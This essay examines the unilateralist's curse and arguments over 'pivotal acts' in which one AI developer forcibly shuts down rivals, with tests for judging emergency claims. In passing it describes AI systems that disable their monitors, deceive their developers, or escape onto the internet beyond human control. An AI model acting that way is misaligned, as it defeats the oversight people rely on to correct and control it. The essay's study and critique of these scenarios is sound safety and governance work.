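People who face the same decision have often read the same forecasts and talked to the same colleagues, so their errors are correlated. Suppose half of the variance in their errors comes from a shared source, and each person still errs 16% of the time. The chance that at least one of five people acts is 41%, compared with 58% if their errors were independent. For twenty people, it is 65% instead of 97%. If they shared all their errors, the chance would stay at 16% however many people there were.

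Shared errors therefore make large numbers of actors less dangerous, but they also make voting less useful. A majority of five people with independent errors would wrongly favour the act only 3% of the time. If half the variance in their errors is shared, this rises to 11%. Dietrich and List make a similar point in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* about the classic theorem that a large enough jury is almost certain to be right. The theorem requires jurors' votes to be independent given the truth, but real jurors have all heard the same evidence, which may be misleading.

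A shared bias towards acting is worse still. If all five people relied on a forecast that made the act look too good by 1, each would err half the time, and so would a majority vote. At least one of them would act 97% of the time. In an earlier version of the paper, *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) treat such optimism as a separate problem, because it would mislead even the only person able to act. A planner whose ten advisers all expect a fast takeoff should ask how many independent sources of evidence they have between them.

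### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity. When several people want to serve the common good and each could act alone, each should become less likely to act, by just enough that the bias toward acting would disappear if everyone did the same. They describe three ways to follow this principle.

People can share their evidence and reasoning. If the five people in the example averaged their estimates and acted only on the result, the chance of a mistake would fall from 58% to about 1%. They would need to know who the others are, have time to talk and be able to talk safely. Sometimes they can't talk safely because the dispute is about whether to reveal the very information they would have to share. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein explains that discussion can also amplify a group's errors, since members often keep quiet about what they know when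 others' statements seem to settle the matter or when they fear disapproval. Asking for written estimates before anyone speaks should reduce this problem.

People who cannot talk to each other can raise their own threshold for acting. A person's decision changes the outcome only if nobody else acts, so each person should judge the act on the assumption that everyone else has decided against it. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best threshold for a case in which acts are as likely to be good as bad, and people's errors in judging an act's value are typically about as large as the differences in value between acts. Each person should act only on an estimate above 0.54 if there are two people, or above 1 if there are four.

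If four people adopt a threshold of 1, the chance that at least one of them does the act worth −1 falls from 50% to 9%. An act worth +1 would still happen 94% of the time, because only one of the four has to be confident enough. To use this method, people have to guess how many others could act and how large their errors are. It also works much less well if only one of the four raises the threshold, since the risk then falls only from 50% to 42%.

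*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the curse in its simplest form affects only people who naively follow their own impressions. A rational person would reason that if nobody else thinks a paper is worth publishing, it probably isn't. But if everyone reasoned this way, everyone would stay silent whatever they thought, so their silence would reveal nothing about their opinions. In equilibrium, each person with a favourable impression publishes only some of the time. *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2012) proves that the best strategy identical people can share without communicating is always an equilibrium, meaning that none of them could improve the outcome by departing from it alone.

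The post gives the example of 15 people whose impressions are right 75% of the time. Each should publish after a favourable impression only about 15% of the time. Its formulas give these results:

| How the 15 decide | Harmful paper comes out | Useful paper stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| Each follows their own impression | 99% | Almost never |
| Each with a favourable impression publishes 15% of the time | 43% | 18% |
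| Majority vote | 2% | 2% |

Rational caution helps a great deal, but the vote is far better because it uses what all 15 know.

Experiments suggest that many people don't adjust correctly. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) reproduces results from Holt and Sherman's 1994 study, in which people bid for items of uncertain value. When winning meant the item was worth less than it seemed, people bid 3.78 on average, although a rational bidder would have bid about 3. When winning carried no such information, they bid 2.03, almost exactly the rational amount, so their mistake was in working out what winning implied. Experience may help, since the LessWrong post cites a study of federal auctions in which firms' bids were impressively rational.

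The last way is to leave the decision to someone else while continuing to think for oneself, which Bostrom and colleagues call "comply in action, defy in thought". Even an arbitrary rule that only the tallest of the five may decide reduces the chance of a mistake from 58% to 16%. A majority vote reduces it to 3%, and people who can't hold a vote can try to imagine how one would go. Existing laws and institutions can also decide, and people can create new procedures where none exist. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to suspend research that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium lasted until February 1975, when participants at a conference at Asilomar, California, agreed on guidelines.

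Deferring requires agreement about who decides. A country's laws are not enough when other countries can act too, because the outcome then depends on the most permissive country, just as it would otherwise depend on the most optimistic person. It can also be unclear who should vote. If three developers could release a system that would affect millions of people, a vote among the three might differ from a vote among the millions. And if five countries could artificially cool the climate, and four promise to accept a vote while the fifth will go ahead regardless, it seems unfair to let the fifth vote.

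### What belief in an imminent takeoff does

In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium atoms could produce a chain reaction and an enormous explosion. He vowed to tell nobody. After war broke out, fear of a German bomb changed his mind, and a conversation with colleagues set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, having concluded that the German threat had been smaller than it seemed and that the United States was more likely to use the bomb than he had thought. The case shows how a belief about a rival's progress, which may turn out to be mistaken, can persuade a cautious person to act alone, though Bostrom and colleagues don't say that Rotblat was wrong to speak.

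Belief in an imminent takeoff can have the same effect, because there seems to be little time to consult. In the example, consultation cut the risk from 58% to 1%. Even one conversation helps. When two people could each act alone, the risk is 29%, but it falls to 8% if they average their estimates first.

Acts that a short deadline seems to justify also tend to be hard to undo. A developer can't recall model weights it has published, and a government can't take back an attack on a rival's data centre. The curse is milder when mistakes can be reversed, although people who disagree may waste a lot of effort repeatedly undoing each other's work. Plans to stop rival developers by force are especially prone to the curse because they combine haste with irreversible harm.

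Belief also affects who is in a position to act. Building a leading AI company takes years, and people who think it a bad idea mostly don't try. Suppose 20 groups consider acquiring the means to do something harmful, and each has a 16% chance of wrongly judging it worthwhile. About three will acquire the means. A vote among those three would be unanimously in favour, even though the other 17 were against. Bostrom and colleagues raise this as a problem for any vote limited to those able to act. For the same reason, asking only the staff of leading AI companies whether a drastic step is justified could give a misleading answer.

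Strong conviction doesn't solve the problem either. Vitalik Buterin, in his essay against building up a lead for the good side, suggests that the average conflict may be between two sides with equally good reasons to think they are right. If so, a developer's certainty that it must win is weak evidence that it should, because its rival is probably just as certain.

People who favour acting alone can reasonably reply that if a catastrophe is weeks away, a long consultation could leave no time to prevent it and might alert someone who would block a necessary act. A developer far ahead of its rivals might also be the only one able to act, so no one else could act out of misplaced optimism. But that developer would still have a 16% chance of error in the example, and it may have reached its position partly because more cautious competitors dropped out. Even with little time, its leaders can raise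 their own threshold for acting without consulting anyone, and they can agree before a takeoff begins on who will decide during it.

### Do existing institutions already deal with it?

In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Stuart Armstrong (2016) accepts the argument but thinks it matters less in practice than it seems to. Institutions have adapted to past problems and often stop one person's mistake from doing much damage. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later tests exist to find such problems. Entrepreneurs often pursue ideas that most people consider worthless, and society benefits from their attempts even though most fail.

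Armstrong names three areas where this protection is weak: small risks of extreme harm, poorly regulated activities, and new technologies. For example, governments in the 1920s were badly equipped to regulate pollution, so the designers of leaded petrol should have taken much more care themselves. Armstrong thought future AI would belong in all three areas, though the AI of 2016 did not.

Governments have since gained some control over AI. The American order against Fable 5 in June shows that a government can now make a company withdraw a model within hours. This protects people only if the government knows about the model and the company still controls it. The order would have been useless if an employee had put the weights online. Armstrong's argument is therefore a good reason to relax about ordinary AI products, but not about secret projects or irreversible acts.

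### Has acting alone mostly been good?

The forum post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects that people who defied the majority have often done enormous good. It mentions Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands, and Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm. People already have plenty of reasons not to act alone, including loyalty to friends, fear of punishment and the difficulty of finding a better approach. A general principle of conformity would add another and could slow progress.

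Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record may favour people who acted alone. They suggest that we may remember these people's successes better than their failures, or that the curse may have done good by offsetting excessive deference to authority. In the 2013 version they call it "embarrassing" that their principle seems to imply Galileo should have obeyed the Church. They also point out that removing only one of two opposing biases can be worse than keeping both, and compare it to wearing a new boot on one foot and an old moccasin on the other. If AI researchers are still too deferential, more conformity could make their decisions worse.

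The examples are less helpful to someone planning a drastic act during a takeoff. Doctors could try washing their hands in one ward and stop if it did no good. Petrov declined to start what might have become an irreversible chain of events. A commenter on the post also points out that the model assumes everyone wants the common good, which clearly wasn't true of slaveholders. Other commenters add that the effects of new technologies are becoming more global and harder to reverse, so past experience may be a poor guide. One of them offers a compromise: "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally." This would keep the independent thinking that made Galileo valuable but leave the most dangerous decisions to a group.

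### When one actor can block a good act

The curse works in reverse when everyone must agree. Suppose five countries must all sign a treaty that is truly worth +1, and each wrongly rejects it 16% of the time. The treaty fails 58% of the time, because the most pessimistic country decides. Bostrom and colleagues cite the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. National interests explain many vetoes, but some may reflect honest mistakes about what is good for the world. The United States, for example, argued that a 2011 resolution condemning Israeli settlements would hinder peace talks.

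An agreement to pause AI development could suffer from both problems. *Does the grand coalition form* (2026) observes that agreements between countries almost always need every party's signature to begin, but that any party can usually withdraw. The most pessimistic country could stop the pause from starting, and the country most optimistic about racing could later end it. If each of the five countries judged afresh at each stage, with a 16% chance of error each time, the agreement would begin and survive only 18% of the time. The real chance would be higher, because countries that liked the agreement enough to sign are more likely to stay.

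Defenders of drastic action can argue that if one timid or mistaken government can block every agreement, waiting for unanimity may be as dangerous as letting anyone act. A better response is to change the voting rule. *Get Rid of Unanimity* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, 2014) argues for majority rule with a separate power of veto, so that an ordinary "no" vote doesn't block a proposal. This could help countries decide on a pause, but they would still need a way to deal with a country that refused to obey.

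### Whistleblowers

Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most people with access to the papers presumably thought leaking them would do more harm than good. If Ellsberg had imagined a vote among those people, the principle of conformity would apparently have required him to stay silent.

Bostrom and colleagues reply that the imagined vote could include outsiders, many of whom would have wanted to know. Outsiders can't vote on a secret they haven't heard, but in the 2013 version, Bostrom and colleagues suggest imagining how a majority would vote if it knew the information. They also admit that conformity can help powerful groups at everyone else's expense. A criminal cartel would be stronger if its bosses all deferred to each other, and so would an AI company if its employees all deferred to each other about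 hiding a danger.

Whistleblowing also differs from most drastic acts because it can let more people take part in a decision. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports Jacob Coxon's warning that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was "acting responsibly". The companies could answer the warning, and the public could judge for itself. But some disclosures can also help people cause harm. In 1979 *The Progressive*, an American magazine, published the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb to encourage public scrutiny of nuclear policy, and its staff accepted that this might help other countries build one. A report on how officials made decisions would have supported that scrutiny with much less danger.

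### Before acting alone

Suppose an engineer discovers that an unreleased model can disable its monitors. The engineer believes a takeoff is weeks away, but managers don't seem worried, and publishing everything, including the method, seems like the only way to make anyone listen. The following procedure applies the remedies above to this case.

1. Write down what the act would achieve, what harm it could do and what evidence would show that it was a mistake. Do this before talking to anyone, so that there is an independent estimate to compare with theirs.
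2. List everyone else who could do the same thing and ask why they haven't. If ten colleagues have seen the same evidence and stayed silent, that is a reason for doubt. It is a much weaker reason if they haven't seen the evidence or would lose their jobs by speaking.
3. Look for a version that others can reverse or respond to. The engineer could report the failed monitors without the method. A company that wants to stop racing could choose the kind of pause that Irving proposes, which ends if nobody follows.
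4. Ask for written estimates from a few people who rely on different evidence and work for different organisations. If confidentiality prevents this, a lawyer or a regulator may be able to hear the case.
5. Raise the threshold. With about four people able to act, the step should still look worthwhile after subtracting the typical error in such estimates. With more people, it should look better still.
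6. Let someone with proper authority decide, such as a board, a regulator, a court or a legislative committee, and settle in advance what would justify overruling them. If the complaint is about that body, go to an independent one.
7. If there seems to be no time for these steps, estimate separately what a delay of one day and one week would cost. An engineer who can't afford a week may still have a day, which is enough for several conversations.
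8. Before going ahead against the others' advice, imagine that everyone with equally strong convictions, including the people on the other side, did the same. If that would be disastrous, the engineer needs a better reason than conviction to be the exception.

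## Plans for one developer to stop all the others by force

Some people who expected a fast takeoff thought for years that humanity would survive only if the first careful developer took a step such as using its AI to shut down every other AI project in the world. They called this kind of step a pivotal act. Other people can challenge the engineer's warning if it is mistaken, but nobody could challenge a developer that had already carried out such a shutdown.

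### How the term narrowed

The term "pivotal act" once had a broader meaning. *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, a LessWrong post, traces it to a 2015 article that defined pivotal acts as "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". The definition was deliberately strict because researchers can nearly always argue that their work helps a little with something important. It excluded anything that merely adds to a large pool of good things, such as a machine that proves theorems for mathematicians. One act that did qualify, and would not require attacking anyone, was using AI to run digital copies of human researchers at very high speed, giving them decades or centuries to work on safety.

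The term spread quickly after MIRI published a series of conversations in 2021, and most people seem to have guessed its meaning from context. It commonly came to have a narrower meaning, in which a developer uses its AI to stop all the others by force. The objections below are to that kind of act, so someone could accept them all and still want to give safety researchers a few extra centuries.

### The case for stopping everyone else

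Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that an AI far more capable than people would kill everyone unless its developer had learned to control it. Even if one developer does learn, he expects five others to be able to destroy the world about two years after the leader could, and, as with the unilateralist's curse, a mistake by any one of them would be enough. An agreement among the leading developers to hold back would only delay the danger, because chips and algorithms would keep improving until weaker groups could build the same thing. He also thinks it wouldn't help much for the careful developer to build only harmless systems, which he compares to a sponge, because they wouldn't stop a rival from destroying the world six months later. He concludes that while very few developers have AGI, they must use it to prevent anyone else from building an unsafe one.

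Yudkowsky also argues that no gentle act would be enough, because if a weak and obviously safe AI could help people stop every dangerous project, they could probably do so today without it. His usual example of a strong enough act is destroying all the specialised chips that AI runs on. He says he does not advocate this, and that it slightly overstates how powerful the AI would have to be. But an AI that powerful could also kill everyone. Although *AGI Ruin* says a developer must act, most of it consists of reasons why nobody is on course to control such an AI, and these are strong reasons to expect the attempt to fail.

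The plan depends on a fast takeoff, since only then could one developer get far enough ahead to overpower everyone else before governments had time to act.

Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, thinks the idea is misguided. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he argues that safe AI systems could reduce the danger in many smaller ways, such as speeding up safety research or demonstrating convincingly what unsafe AI could do. He also points out that a developer strong enough to restrict everyone's computers could impose any other policy it liked. Governments would be right to see such a developer as a threat to their existence, and he thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how strongly they would respond.

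### Critch's criticism

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who had heard the argument from dozens of people, published two posts against it in 2022. He accepts that AGI could cause human extinction and that someone will probably build an unsafe one if the world allows other projects to continue. But proponents usually say "if the first developer allows" it, and Critch thinks this wording hides the mistake of assuming that only the developer can act.

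Before a company builds AGI, it will probably build other systems with surprising abilities. It can demonstrate these to influential people with no stake in the company who didn't believe such abilities were possible. Those people can then help regulate every developer. Critch doesn't want to leave the work entirely to governments and expects companies to contribute advice and technology. He argues that the danger of later projects gives the world a reason to stop them, which is different from giving one company a reason to attack them.

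Critch also argues that the plan does harm long before anyone carries it out. A company that intends to shut down its rivals has to hire people who will accept a hostile attitude to the rest of the world, and those people will find it hard to work with other organisations in good faith. As the company grows and its staff know each other less well, they may start to suspect any colleague with doubts of planning to betray them. In his second post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), he adds that a chief executive would have reason to fear such employees, because someone willing to break the law for the greater good might leave with a copy of the AI and use it against the company.

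If the company built a very powerful system, its staff would feel pressure to use it before competitors could stop them or prepare a defence. Competitors would meanwhile hear about the plan from people who had changed jobs. Fearing for their property, and perhaps their lives, they would have a strong reason to finish first. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, this is a rise in enmity, which leads even the leader to take fewer precautions.

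One commenter replied that the company's intentions hardly matter, because a safe AI would talk the company out of a foolish act or into a wise one. On this view, rivals can foresee this and have no reason to react to what the company says beforehand. But this assumes rivals will trust that an AI they have never seen is safe and cares about their interests. The company also has to choose its staff years before the AI can advise anyone.

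### Who should hold the off-switch?

Critch thinks humanity should have the emergency power to disable the hardware behind an AI that has escaped onto the internet, or behind a reckless country's project, preferably without explosives. But he opposes AI developers planning to build and use this power themselves. A developer would probably rely on its own AI to plan or carry out the shutdown, and that AI might be deceiving the developer. The plan would also frighten other developers in a way that a public emergency service would not.

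Another reason to separate the two jobs is that a developer that decides which projects are too dangerous is judging its own competitors, and has an obvious interest in ruling against them. An agency that doesn't build AI lacks that motive, though it may have others. No other American agency reviewed the June order against Fable 5, which shows how few checks there can be on a government's use of this power. Whoever holds the power should have to show evidence to someone else, and people who don't depend on it should be able to remove them.

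*MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* similarly called on governments and AI companies to install an "off-switch" so they could shut everything down if they later decided to. A system that had escaped, or one in another country, would be much harder to switch off than Fable 5 was. In a recent memo, MIRI warns that AI agents will probably soon become self-sufficient and able to operate outside human control, at which point no company or government could simply shut them down. If that is right, governments have to prepare a shutdown power before a takeoff begins.

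### Could outsiders act in time?

Many replies to Critch accepted that planning a pivotal act has serious downsides but objected that he had offered no workable alternative. One commenter wrote that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan, and that calling something the United Nations' job is no use if nobody can make the United Nations care. On this view, proponents of pivotal acts have considered governments and lost hope in them.

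Whether force or persuasion is safer depends on the probabilities assigned to each, as an invented example shows. Suppose that leaving other projects alone carries a 90% risk of catastrophe, that shutting them down by force carries a 40% risk, and that effective regulation would reduce the risk to 10%. If q is the chance of persuading governments in time, relying on persuasion carries a risk of 0.9(1 − q) + 0.1q, or 0.9 − 0.8q. Persuasion is then safer only if q is above 62.5%. If force carried a 70% risk, which is still optimistic by the standards of *AGI Ruin*, persuasion would be safer whenever q was above 25%.

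Another commenter on Critch's posts pointed out that planning a pivotal act makes decision-makers less likely to trust or cooperate with the people planning it. A developer that tries persuasion first but keeps force in reserve therefore lowers q.

Outsiders are listening more than they were in 2022. At the United Nations in September 2026, world leaders called for reining in the race to superintelligence. Aguirre (2026), writing in *Statement* for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, welcomed their calls but added that the urgency of the situation required practical solutions. Such speeches are good evidence that outsiders can be persuaded to worry, but much weaker evidence that governments could agree on a shutdown during a takeoff lasting three months.

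### Should people stop discussing it?

Rob Bensinger of MIRI worried that Critch's criticism would make pivotal acts shameful to discuss. Even if there is only a 10% chance that humanity will need one, treating anyone who mentions the idea as a villain would leave people unprepared for that case, and they might rush into an unexamined plan at the last minute. Bensinger also argued that making one project less likely to cause harm doesn't necessarily make the world safer. When American regulators blocked COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, they reduced the harm that bad tests could do, but the lack of testing did much more harm. Extra committees could similarly slow down the most careful AI project until a careless one overtook it.

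This is a good argument for discussing the idea openly, as Critch himself did at length, but a weaker one for letting a developer adopt the plan. Outside researchers can study emergency shutdowns without recruiting anyone to carry them out, and publishing the general case for and against them lets critics find mistakes. Critch, who had met at least a dozen people who were serious about destroying rivals' hardware, also objected to ambiguous jokes about it because listeners can't tell whether the speaker means it.

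### Change through many actors

In his second post, Critch distinguishes a pivotal act, in which one institution imposes a decisive change on the world, from a pivotal process, in which several states and companies each make part of the same change. His example is a much more secure internet with a network of devices that physically shut down any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. Different organisations could design the devices, build them and install them in different countries. Critch thinks a pivotal process would be safer because the world would not change all at once, and easier because the organisations would not constantly alarm everyone else or need staff willing to attack other companies.

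Yudkowsky asked who would run this network, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to countries that refused. He said he had deliberately chosen a frightening example because vague proposals can easily sound less frightening than they are. Another commenter, who had spent a career on hardware and software systems, asked what would happen if the network was in the United States and detected a rogue AI in China, or if the detection was a mistake. A detector that reacts quickly will shut down harmless computers, but waiting for certainty may mean missing a rogue AI.

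These objections seriously weaken the example, which Critch had offered only as a placeholder, and they also apply to more developed plans. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which sets out Plan A, countries delay superintelligence until 2040 and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. The countries also deliberately enter a regime of "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side could destroy the other's computing power. A plan spread over many actors still needs force, but no one company decides alone when to use it, and those who might suffer from it have a say in the rules.

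This dispute comes from a disagreement about how the world becomes safe. One of Bensinger's critics compared AI to a nuclear power station, where safety comes mostly from many layers of protection. Armed men storming the control room at Chernobyl could have prevented the disaster, but nobody would design a power station to rely on that. Bensinger thought of a pivotal act as a specific key to a specific lock, and expected to need one because he expected AGI to be a sudden and enormous change. Each thought the other's approach had roughly a 2–5% chance of being what saved the world. Without the premise of a sudden change, there is much less reason to want a single decisive act.

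### MIRI's change of strategy

MIRI, the organisation most closely associated with pivotal acts, now campaigns for governments to stop all developers, including the careful ones. According to *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026), people in AI safety generally thought until about 2023 that a global pause had little chance, then became more hopeful as the public realised what ChatGPT implied. *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* similarly says that MIRI changed its strategy in 2023 because policymakers had begun to discuss extinction and meaningful regulation seemed more likely.

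In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), Yudkowsky still supported the use of force. He called for international agreements and for governments to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war. But states would use this force to uphold a public ban, whereas a private company would carry out a pivotal act without warning. Under a ban, countries would know in advance what would provoke an attack and how to avoid one. A country that had never accepted the ban might still treat an airstrike as an act of war.

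MIRI has since tried to turn the idea into something governments could sign. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, proposed an international body to monitor AI development, enforce a ban on large training runs and restrict research. MIRI published a full draft agreement of more than fifty pages that November, and its *Announcing* (2026) mentions an op-ed asking the US government to lead a global halt. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, believe the draft would be technically sufficient if countries implemented it today, though advances in AI could make it less effective. They admit that the political will does not yet exist.

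MIRI's leaders remain at least as worried about the danger as before. *The Problem*, which they published in 2025, puts the chance of extinction above 90% without an aggressive response from governments. They said they changed strategy because governments had become more likely to act, so the change does not mean that they accept everything Critch said. Still, a lasting halt that many states enforced together would be close to what he meant by a pivotal process.

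Christiano has moved towards their view of the timing, but has not adopted the plan for one developer to stop the others by force. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that in November Christiano predicted very rapid progress, with a possible AI takeover within six to twelve months. Christiano responded by calling for a pause until safety and security are in much better shape.

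## How to judge appeals to emergency

Christiano and the early supporters of pivotal acts all believed that time may be short but drew very different conclusions, so a forecast of a fast takeoff isn't enough to determine what anyone may do about it. People who want to use unlawful means often rely on emergency framing, which presents a situation as so urgent and grave that people should set aside normal rules and consultation.

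### The missing premises

The argument usually runs as follows:

1. The danger is extreme.
2. Little time remains.
3. Normal means, such as laws and negotiations, are too slow.
4. Therefore we may do something that is normally forbidden.

A fast takeoff would support the second and third premises. But the conclusion does not follow even if all three are true, because none of them is about the effects of the act. If your house is on fire and the fire brigade is an hour away, breaking your neighbour's windows still won't help. The argument also needs the premises that the act would probably avert the danger and would not do comparable harm.

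Evidence that AI is dangerous does not show that a particular drastic act would help. Yudkowsky gives a deliberately absurd example of this in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), where a parent's certainty that a child has terminal cancer does not make killing puppies a cure.

### How a threat becomes an emergency

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), the political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde describe how leaders get permission to break rules. A speaker declares that something valuable, such as a nation, faces a threat to its existence. If the audience accepts the claim, the speaker can use measures that people would normally resist, such as secrecy or rule by decree. Buzan and colleagues call this securitization. If the audience doesn't accept the claim, the speaker has only made a "securitizing move".

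By this standard, most talk of extinction from AI has appealed to emergency without producing emergency measures. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) note that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about extinction to the European Parliament in 2023, but Europe went on regulating AI through ordinary legislation. The American order against Fable 5 came closer to an emergency measure, since one department cited national security and acted alone.

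Securitization theory explains how a claim gains political force, but it does not test whether the claim is true. Some writers on AI use "securitization" more loosely. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, Lindsay (2025) applies it to the incentive to exaggerate, and points out that AI companies and defence contractors can both profit from talk of a race to superintelligence. A threat can still be real when exaggerating it is profitable. Lindsay also puts the chance of AGI in the next few years at approximately zero, which is much harder to defend now that AI does a large share of AI research.

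Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. They also describe a habit of reasoning that the philosopher Alfred Nordmann calls a "foreshortening of the conditional". For example, someone says that if AI could design its own successors, people might lose control within months, and the discussion then turns to what to do in those months, as though the condition had been met. Their warning about this habit is fair, but the review is a poor guide to the current evidence because they searched for papers in September 2024 and excluded the blogs and reports where much of the debate takes place.

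Emergency framing can also change who makes the decisions. In *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, O'Shaughnessy (2023) argued that urgency pushes AI policy into forums such as the US National Security Council and the G7 group of rich countries, which concentrate on rivalry between great powers and leave out civil rights groups and poorer countries. He also thought that belief in imminent superintelligence could push officials towards costly measures, such as harsher restrictions on China's access to chips. He underestimated how quickly AI would advance, but his argument about who takes part in the decisions doesn't depend on that. Security officials do need to handle some matters in private, as the weak cryptography showed, but this gives them no special claim to decide how fast companies should develop AI.

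### When may moral rules give way?

Few people believe that moral rules hold whatever the consequences. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the political philosopher Michael Walzer argues that a state may deliberately attack civilians only in a "supreme emergency". The danger must be imminent and of an extraordinary kind, such as the enslavement or massacre of a people, so the fear of losing a war is not enough alone.

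Walzer's main example is Britain's bombing of German cities. He thinks Britain may have had the excuse of supreme emergency while it faced Nazi Germany almost alone and had no other way to strike back. The excuse ended once the Soviet Union and the United States had joined the war and Britain had other means, but the bombing grew heavier, and most of the German civilians it killed died after that point. Walzer also holds that leaders who break the rule in a supreme emergency are still guilty of breaking it. He doesn't extend the excuse to private individuals, who may defend themselves against an attacker but may not kill innocent people to save their own lives. So a company that appealed to Walzer would first have to explain why it may act as a state does.

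Other philosophers hold that moral rules stop applying once following them would allow harm above some threshold. On this view, it is wrong to kill an innocent person to save two others, but killing one to save thousands might be permissible. Critics object that any exact threshold is arbitrary. If it is 1,000 lives, one more person in danger can turn a murder into a permissible act or even a duty. Defenders can reply that many sensible boundaries are vague, and that we can still recognise clear cases on each side.

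Extinction creates a more serious problem for this view. Suppose the threshold is 1,000 lives and an act has a one-in-a-million chance of saving all eight billion people. The act saves 8,000 lives on average, so if the threshold applies to averages, almost any act that someone connects with extinction is permissible. A threshold can restrain people only if the act must also be likely to prevent the harm.

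### Distrusting your own reasoning

Yudkowsky's *Ends Don’t Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008) argues that people should distrust their own reasoning whenever it concludes that they should do harm for the greater good. He suggests that people evolved to believe sincerely that they should take power for everyone's benefit, and then to use it for their own. He calls this running on "corrupted hardware". People cannot correct this flaw by checking whether seizing power seems right, because the flaw makes it seem right. Yudkowsky therefore recommends a rule against cheating to seize power "even for the good of the tribe".

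An invented example shows why a rule can do better than case-by-case judgement. Suppose people consider breaking a serious rule in 1,000 situations, and doing so would help in ten. They recognise nine of those ten, but they also wrongly think it would help in 99 of the other 990. They are therefore right in only nine of the 108 cases where they think breaking the rule is justified, or about 8%. A ban would prevent the 99 mistakes, but also the nine violations that would have helped.

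Yudkowsky acknowledges that this reasoning still judges a rule by its consequences. He adds that the rule is for people and would not bind AI systems that made well-calibrated judgements and that power did not tend to corrupt. This exception can't easily justify plans for a developer's AI to stop all rivals, because people would still have to decide that the AI was trustworthy and let it act.

The size of the harms also matters. With these numbers, the ban is better only if missing a real emergency does less than eleven times as much harm as wrongly breaking the rule. Someone who expects extinction will say that missing one does far more harm. But a mistaken act during a takeoff could also be catastrophic, for example if it started a nuclear war or persuaded a rival to drop its safety tests. For the reason Yudkowsky gives, the person considering the act is unlikely to estimate either harm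 well.

### Real emergencies

Caution about declaring an emergency can also cause deaths. In March 2014, the World Health Organization (WHO) reported an outbreak of Ebola in Guinea. It did not declare an international emergency until August 8, when nearly 1,000 people had died. The outbreak eventually killed more than 11,000, and an independent panel later criticised the delay as unjustifiable. An AI that was copying itself onto other companies' computers might leave much less time to respond.

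But the WHO could have acted sooner without breaking any rules. Its member states had already agreed on a procedure in which a committee of experts advises the director-general, who can then declare an emergency and issue recommendations. The recommendations expire after three months unless the director-general extends them.

A shutdown power for AI that governments had prepared in advance could work the same way. Some reviews are also quick. A judge, for example, can hear an urgent case within a day. Anyone who says there is no time for review should therefore have to say which kind of review they mean and how long it would take.

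### Five tests

A planner can put the following questions to anyone who claims that an emergency permits a normally forbidden act.

1. **Is it necessary?** The advocate should name the lawful alternatives and explain why each would fail. Nobody should assume that regulators will ignore a warning before anyone has given them one.
2. **Is it likely to work?** What counts is how far the act would reduce the danger. If the risk of catastrophe is 90% and the act would bring it down to 89%, the advocate can claim credit for one percentage point.
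3. **Is it proportionate?** The harm includes retaliation, lost trust and the example it sets for others. If a milder act would achieve nearly as much, the planner should choose that one.
4. **Can others review it?** Someone independent should see the evidence and have the power to stop the act. If the evidence is secret, a judge or a committee with security clearance can examine it. Review afterwards is enough only if people can still undo most of the damage.
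5. **Is it limited in time?** The act needs an end date and a condition that would end it sooner. Someone other than its supporters should decide whether that condition has been met.

These tests would reject some justified acts, but they could greatly improve on unaided judgement. Suppose that in the earlier example they let through eight of the ten real emergencies and only five of the 990 false ones. An act that passed would then be justified about 62% of the time instead of 8%. Nobody knows the true figures, and an advocate can talk a friendly reviewer into a "yes". The fourth test matters most because it stops the advocate from controlling the answers to the other four.

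### The Manhattan Project after the German threat

There was a strong case for starting the Manhattan Project. German chemists had discovered fission in 1938, Germany had some of the world's best physicists, and nobody in Britain or the United States could rule out a Nazi bomb. The United States responded drastically to this serious danger, with a secret project that cost about $2 billion, most of it hidden from Congress.

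In November 1944, an Allied intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was not close to building an atomic bomb. At about this time, James Chadwick, the head of the British team at the Manhattan Project's Los Alamos laboratory, told Joseph Rotblat, who worked there, that the Germans had given up. Rotblat asked to leave and was gone by the end of the year, but almost nobody else left for reasons of conscience.

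| Test | When the project began | At the end of 1944 |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary? | Probably, since a German bomb was a real possibility | No longer, as a defence against a German bomb |
| Likely to work? | Uncertain, but physicists had good reasons to think so | A bomb was likely, but there was no German one to deter |
| Proportionate? | A deterrent against Hitler could justify a great deal | The main remaining use was against Japan |
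| Reviewable? | Only by a few officials | Only by a few officials |
| Limited in time? | No agreed condition for stopping | Work continued |

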